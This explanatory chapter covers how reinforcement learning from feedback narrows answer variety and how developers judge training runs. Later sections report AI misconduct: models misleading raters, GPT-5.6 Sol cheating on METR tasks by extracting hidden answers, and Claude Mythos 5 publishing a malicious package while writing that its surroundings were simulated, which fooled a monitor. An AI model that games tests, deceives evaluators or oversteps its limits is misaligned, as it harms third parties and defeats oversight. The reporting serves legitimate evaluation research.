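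Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further with reinforcement learning at β = 0.05. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's summaries above those of the model that was only fine-tuned, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were not in the training data. In a separate test of instruction following, the model trained with reinforcement learning did much better on requests with several steps, which were the least like the training data.

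To measure variety, the team generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post were much more alike in both wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts how often the summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Variety across summaries of different posts fell only slightly.

Choosing the best of 16 summaries with the same reward model did not reduce the measured variety in wording or meaning across posts, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the loss of variety after reinforcement learning. Something in that training must have contributed. Kirk and colleagues also looked for a loss of variety in instruction following and found no meaningful difference, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

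### Raters' preference for familiar text

Part of the narrowing may come from the comparisons themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They estimate how familiar a text is from its probability under a model with no training on human feedback, and assume that

reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

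A positive α means that raters favour familiar text over equally good but unusual text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

optimal probability ∝ reference probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Suppose the reference model tells a familiar joke 75% of the time and an equally good but unusual one 25% of the time. Without typicality bias, the optimal policy keeps these proportions. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 3, so the odds rise from 3:1 to 27:1. The policy then tells the familiar joke 96% of the time.

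*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still found the more familiar text more helpful. The paper estimates α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. These values can't be used directly in the formula above because they are based on probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Familiar text may also be clearer, which is a good reason to prefer it, so some of the measured effect may not be bias.

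### Similarity within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared more than 70 models. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, selected 100 of them and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both replied "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

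Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers, mostly to different questions, had a similarity of only 0.1–0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison makes 0.8 look more remarkable than it is, because two answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. They took answers from 43 of the original models and paired those that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8.

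Some excess similarity remains even with min-p, a way of sampling tokens that is meant to increase variety. When Jiang and colleagues used it, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt still had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The two teams also disagree about how to describe the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and the answers formed two visible groups on a plot, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 such answers from the 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, and the rest used many other metaphors. The answers varied little, but they did include some alternatives that a better prompt might bring out. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer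 and colleagues tried.

Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also repeat one another. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of a set of answers. Reward models matched these ratings less well when the answers were similar in overall quality but people disagreed about them. In such cases, an arbitrary gap between two scores can remove an answer many users would prefer.

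### Why correct methods disappear

When a verifier provides the reward, every correct answer earns the same amount, so the optimal policy would produce correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. In practice, training changes these proportions because the model learns from samples, and common answers appear in the samples more often.

Suppose a model solves an equation by factoring 60% of the time and by completing the square 20% of the time, and gets it wrong 20% of the time. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number for each of these outcomes, the average update is proportional to

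probability × (reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.8, so the updates are 0.12 for factoring, 0.04 for completing the square and −0.16 for the wrong answer. Factoring gains more than completing the square even though both methods are correct, and each update makes the next one favour factoring more strongly. Over many updates, the model becomes nearly certain of each next token, which researchers call entropy collapse.

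To see whether a model has lost the ability to solve problems, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might solve an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 3% of the time. Training might then raise the success rate on the easy problem to 90% but lower it on the hard one to 0.1%. The table gives the average over the two problems.

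| Answers sampled (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 45.1% |
| 8 | 57.9% | 50.4% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 61.3% |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks for a single answer, but the base model is better for someone who can generate many answers and check them all.

### Does training extend what a model can solve?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after training with verifiers. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

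A model given enough attempts can guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model had solved in a collection of school mathematics. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. In a hard competition, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. They concluded that training had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, without adding new ones. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's written solutions did extend what a model could solve.

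Later work mostly accepts the measurements but disputes that conclusion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that the usual training method can hardly improve pass@256. If one of eight sampled answers to a problem is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, 1 − (7/8)^256, is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can only sharpen the policy. The estimate is sometimes too high, since a problem with a true success rate of 0.2% still yields a success in about 1.6% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 40%. But most problems with an observed success have little room to improve on pass@256.

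Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so by the end most of the training was on problems it had nearly mastered. The results on two harder benchmarks between the fifth and last passes were as follows.

| | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
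|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| pass@256 | 75.2% | 70.6% |

The team also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though a larger number of others became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. GRPO would learn nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, but a reward of −1 for each wrong answer still moves the policy away from answers it has already tried.

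*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that sharpening existing skills can also let a model solve new problems. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. The model hasn't learned a new kind of step, but a user who draws a few answers will now probably get a correct one.

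A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes a consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. On tasks well within that limit, training mostly makes the model choose its good solutions more often. Near the limit, it may produce new behaviour. This view fits the evidence better than the claim that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities, although ordinary training methods can clearly make a model lose solutions.

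### What the remedies cost

Stopping early is the easiest remedy in these experiments. After five passes, Chen and colleagues' model scored only 0.4 points lower on pass@1 than after the full run, and 4.6 points higher on pass@256. They also propose a method that estimates how much each problem can still add to pass@k and shifts training towards the problems that can add most.

A larger KL penalty failed to preserve variety in two studies, although in theory it should. Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient lowered the quality of summaries, as expected, but also made summaries of the same post *less* varied. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty to a verifier-trained model, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell a lot. Neither study establishes why, so developers should measure variety rather than assume that a larger penalty protects it.

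Entropy control adds a bonus for uncertainty about the next token, or raises the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Both methods spread probability over bad continuations as well as good ones. If each token's chance of ruining the answer rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the share of 500-token answers without a ruinous token drops from 95% to 61%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also argues against applying the same control everywhere, because easy problems benefit from sharpening and only problems near the edge of the model's ability need their entropy preserved. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the added randomness didn't make up for the lost solutions.

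A diversity reward gives the policy a higher score for answers that differ from the others in the same group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) proposes training for diversity and quality together. How the two scores are combined matters a great deal, as three answers with invented scores illustrate.

| Answer | Quality | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
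| Good and familiar | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Good and unusual | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Adding the quality and novelty scores gives nonsense a higher reward than the good familiar answer. Multiplying them gives nonsense a reward of zero, but it also strongly encourages the policy to avoid familiar answers, even when they are the best ones. The novelty score is another proxy that the policy can exploit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers express the same idea, so a policy could increase a bonus based on it by changing its vocabulary.

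Developers and users can also ask for several answers at once, without changing the model. *Verbalized Sampling* tested a prompt that asks for five answers with the probability of each. It used about ten models from 2024 and 2025, with 30 samples for each poem, story or joke. The diversity scores below are 100 × (1 − average cosine similarity), and people rated pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

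| | One answer per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, people's rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people's rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people's rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, but with them an automatic judge scored the quality of the answers 4.3 points lower for smaller models and 2.7 points lower for larger ones, on a scale where poems averaged roughly 60 to 66. When the prompt also asked the model to think step by step first, the smaller models' scores barely fell and the larger models' scores rose by 1.6 points.

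*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent check, found less favourable results when it measured how many of the valid answers to simple questions a model could list. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to the paper's own prompt raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. Asking plainly for many different answers is therefore a sensible first step.

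Rewording a request for a single answer adds less variety than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues tried variations such as telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The answers' embeddings spread out considerably, and the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The team did not test whether quality suffered.

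### When a narrow range of answers is better

Many questions have only one correct answer, so variety in the substance of the model's answers is error. If asked for the capital of Australia, a model that answers Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney or Melbourne otherwise is worse than one that always answers Canberra. Someone who asks once and can't check the answer depends on pass@1 and doesn't benefit from a higher pass@256.

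Refusals need consistency even more, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses a request for help with a weapon 95% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, according to the pass@k formula. If it refuses 99.9% of the time, the chance is 2%. The wording of a refusal can still vary, and probably should, since a frightened teenager and a curious chemist need different explanations.

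A developer who trains one model for everything therefore has to train it differently on different kinds of prompts. The developer can keep a reward that strongly favours one answer for factual and safety prompts, but round the scores to a few levels for stories and brainstorming, as an earlier section described. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may suit these open-ended uses better than reinforcement learning.

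### Losing variety slows later learning

Even when the final model should give one answer, its samples need to vary while it is still learning which answer is best. Suppose a better method has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample. In groups of eight samples, it appears in about one group in three, and GRPO can reinforce it. If earlier training has cut that chance to 0.1%, it appears in about one group in 125. Training then needs some 40 times as many groups to sample the better method as often, and the policy meanwhile becomes more likely to use the worse one.

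Repetitive answers also make poor training data for other models. In *Verbalized Sampling*, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions, another model solved them, and the team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results. The Qwen model's average accuracy on three benchmarks was 40.7% before this training. Accuracy fell to 34.5% when GPT-4.1 had written the questions one at a time, but rose to 42.1% when GPT-4.1 had listed five per request and to 45.5% when it had also given their probabilities. The effect was smaller for the two other models the team fine-tuned.

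*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking three numbers during training: the entropy of the answers, the share of phrases that are unique and the spread of the rewards. Any one of them can fall for a good reason, for example because the model has learned the correct format, but if all three fall together, the policy is probably collapsing. Returning to an earlier checkpoint then makes more sense than raising the temperature, because a higher temperature can't reliably restore methods that training has almost removed.

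## Judging whether training helped or harmed

After a training run, a developer has several saved versions of the policy and must decide whether any of them is better than the model that training started from. The proxy reward can't settle this, because it usually rises whether or not the answers improve. A developer can evaluate the versions in this order:

1. Compare them on measures that training did not use as rewards.
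2. Correct the comparison for length.
3. Have experts check a sample of answers, with enough time and access to sources.
4. Test for known side effects.
5. Read transcripts from late in training.

The cheaper steps come first, so experts don't spend time on versions that are clearly worse.

### Comparing the saved versions

Developers should choose the measures before training, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever one improved. Every version, including the starting model, should answer the same prompts, and the judges should not know which version wrote which answer.

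The comparison also has to include versions of the policy from late in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, made several edits to a reward model and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with each. They tracked the gap between the proxy reward and a gold reward from two stronger reward models. By step 200, the ranking of their experimental edits was roughly the reverse of that in the first 30 steps, so a developer who chose an edit after a short trial could have picked one of the worst. Three other upgrades of the reward model, which were more realistic, kept their order.

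To correct for length, one can fit a simple formula to many pairs of answers:

log-odds that the new version wins = a + b × log(new length / old length)

The constant a gives the log-odds that the new version wins when the answers are equal in length. Suppose the new version wins 62% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.49, and its answers are typically 1.5 times as long. If b is 1, length accounts for log 1.5 = 0.41 of this, leaving a = 0.08, or a win rate of 52%. Since extra length can be useful, developers should report both win rates and let the experts judge whether the added text is worth reading.

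Formatting needs a similar check, preferably one that removes all of it at once. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, removing headers and bold type lowered the original reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03. Removing all three together lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the separate drops.

### When the measures disagree

The table gives the likely meaning of each combination of proxy reward and independent measure.

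| Proxy reward | Independent measure | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Training is probably helping | Continue, but check length, side effects and expert judgements |
| Rises | Falls | Overoptimisation or reward hacking | Return to the best earlier version, read the answers where the measures differ most, and repair the reward |
| Falls | Rises | The reward undervalues good answers, or the independent measure is flawed | Confirm that the reward model stayed the same, then have experts judge the answers |
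| Falls | Falls | Unstable training or a software fault | Stop, return to an earlier version, and check the settings and the data |

If the proxy rises while the independent measure stays flat, the earlier version is usually the better choice. When both rise, the conclusion depends on whether the independent measure shares the reward's faults. Ordinary human approval often shares them, because the reward model learned from people who judged answers in the same way.

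### Why approval is not enough

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared approval with correctness on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a Python program. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then asked people whether outputs from before and after training were correct. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

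For the questions, the team tried a specialised reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming tasks, they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
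| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so the increase cannot be due to the model failing different problems after training. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

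Training can raise approval while making it a weaker sign that an answer is correct. Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Total approval is 55%, and 64% of the approved answers are correct. If training raises only the approval of wrong answers, to 65%, total approval rises to 67.5%, but the share of approved answers that are correct falls to 52%.

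However, the experiment had serious faults, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. Under these conditions, the policy could learn little except how to make its answers sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

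They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, using Llama 3.1, a newer model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the text again but kept their other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original result.

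Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two set-ups. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters cannot check long sources either. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, but not of withholding it from the policy. The original study still shows that approval can rise when correctness does not, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, so neither study measures how well current models mislead people.

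Developers can measure the problem in their own models by giving the same answers to ordinary raters and to experts with no time limit. They can then compare the share of wrong answers that the ordinary raters approve from the model before and after training. With 100 wrong answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a rise from 40% to 65% would be clear, but a rise of 10 points could be chance.

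### Testing for side effects

A model can give more correct answers and still get worse in other ways. Developers should test each version for sycophancy, invented facts, missing caveats, needless refusals and loss of variety. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it reviewed the GPT-4o update. Tests for cheating need to show the model a score, because Anthropic's reward-seeking model behaved well when it couldn't see one.

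*Machine Bullshit* (2025) illustrates how satisfaction can hide a side effect. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

Tests do not always find a suspected side effect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared public models after supervised fine-tuning with models after DPO to see how often they responded to harmful requests with fake answers, which look compliant but are useless. The supervised fine-tuned models gave fake answers slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. The comparison covered only six checkpoints, so it could have missed any effect that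 was not very large.

### Reading transcripts from late in training

Gaming often becomes common only late in a run, so late transcripts are the most useful. A random sample shows how often a behaviour occurs. Developers should also read the highest-scoring answers and those where the proxy and the independent measure differ most.

Transcripts can show behaviour that scores don't record. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to perform example tasks on random web pages. The model found a police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a false tip. Anthropic discovered this only by reviewing the transcripts.

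When a language model reviews transcripts, developers should show it each one both with and without the policy's written reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on a serious incident involving Claude Mythos 5, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, the monitor caught the model only because its reasoning acknowledged the harm.

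Reviewers' ability to find problems also needs testing. Researchers at Anthropic had four teams investigate a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases and conceal this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar model that other developers can use to check whether their own methods would find the problem.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

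Cheating can also distort the independent measure, because the developer's rule for scoring it can determine whether training appears to have helped. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks honestly before training. Afterwards it solves 35 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 35. Its score falls from 40% to 35% if cheating counts as failure, but rises to 65% if cheating counts as success. If the developer drops the tasks on which the model cheated, the score rises to 50% (35 out of 70).

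METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It defines cheating as trying to do better by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

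| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

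A developer comparing two versions should report all three figures, then repair the exploited tasks and run both versions again. If training lowers the rate of detected cheating, the developer should check that result too. METR warned that if future models show far fewer faults, they may have learned to evade detection.

### What Anthropic's audits missed

An evaluation covers only the situations that its designers thought to include. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed the four security incidents mentioned earlier. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to have no internet access while it attacked a fictional company, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

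Anthropic found that the models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgement for only about 1% of its actions.

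The audits before release gave no warning of anything this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates don't predict ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also did severe harm only when they considered the situation at least partly fake, as it was in these tests.

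Anthropic is expanding its audits to include impossible tasks, runs of thousands of steps, and settings with several agents, but it says finding every failure before release is an unsolved problem.

### Finding out whether the reward was responsible

Bad behaviour after reinforcement learning may come from the reward, but it may also have existed beforehand or come from the training data, the instructions or the test itself.

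If a reward steadily favours a behaviour, that behaviour should become more common during training. Anthropic found no such rise in biased reasoning. A classifier flagged it in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. In four other models, the rate also fell or stayed roughly flat. Anthropic concluded that its environments did not appear to encourage the behaviour directly, and found no definitive root cause.

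This makes a simple reward-based explanation less likely but does not rule one out. The flagged cases were much milder than the incident, and a steady overall rate could hide an increase in a few environments. Flawed tasks also played some part. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model's excuse was essentially that the tests would not check what it was doing.

Developers can look for the reward's influence more directly by sampling several answers to each prompt. Wang and colleagues predict the effect of editing a reward model with

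change in behaviour ≈ κ × covariance of the behaviour and the change in reward

Wang and colleagues calculate the covariance among answers to the same prompt, then average it over prompts. The constant κ depends on the amount of training. Suppose two of eight answers flatter the user, and a new reward raises the scores of those two by 0.4 points and leaves the rest unchanged. The covariance between flattery and the change in reward is 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.075, so flattery should increase. If all eight answers flatter the user, the covariance is zero. In the main experiment, this method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast.

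A forecast still needs confirmation from comparison runs, which differ in one respect at a time.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| The model before and after training | Something in the training changed the behaviour |
| Training with and without the suspected reward | The reward contributed |
| The same reward with different tasks or data | The tasks or data contributed |
| The same trained model with different instructions or tools | The conditions of use contributed |

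Suppose the sycophancy rate is 12% before training, 30% after training with the suspected reward and 22% after training without it. The reward accounts for 8 of the 18 points, and the rest of the training for 10. But runs that differ only in their random seed also give different results. If their standard deviation is 3 points, the difference between one pair of runs has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the 8-point gap could be due to chance. Four pairs would reduce the standard error to 2.1 points.

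Changing two things at once makes the result hard to interpret, as with Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with a few environments that taught it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It trained another without those environments and with a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between runs, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the environments a mistake, but the effect of removing them could not be separated from the effect of the penalty by comparing those two runs alone.

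Anthropic later took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of these environments. Biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with lower being better, averaged about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the new version. On this measure, the rest of Mythos 5's training had reduced the problem, but by less than it could have. The harm seems to come partly from training that Anthropic left out, rather than from a reward that made the model steadily worse.

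A flawed reward can cause serious harm. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack. In one simulation, this version attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. Training a model to reward hack is therefore a possible cause of such attacks, but the simulation does not establish that it was the cause in Mythos 5.

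Retraining a reward model can change a policy even if the intended edit has no effect, so Wang and colleagues included a placebo. They retrained the original reward model on the same extra pairs of answers used for the edited models, but with labels that reproduced its existing preferences. From each of six starting policies, they trained one copy with the placebo and eight with different edits, 54 runs in all, using the same random seed and order of prompts. Under two edits that raised the reward for closing summaries and lowered it for headers, answers unexpectedly grew until 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit. The placebo runs differed only in lacking the edit, so the team could attribute this growth to the edited reward, even though no edit had targeted length.
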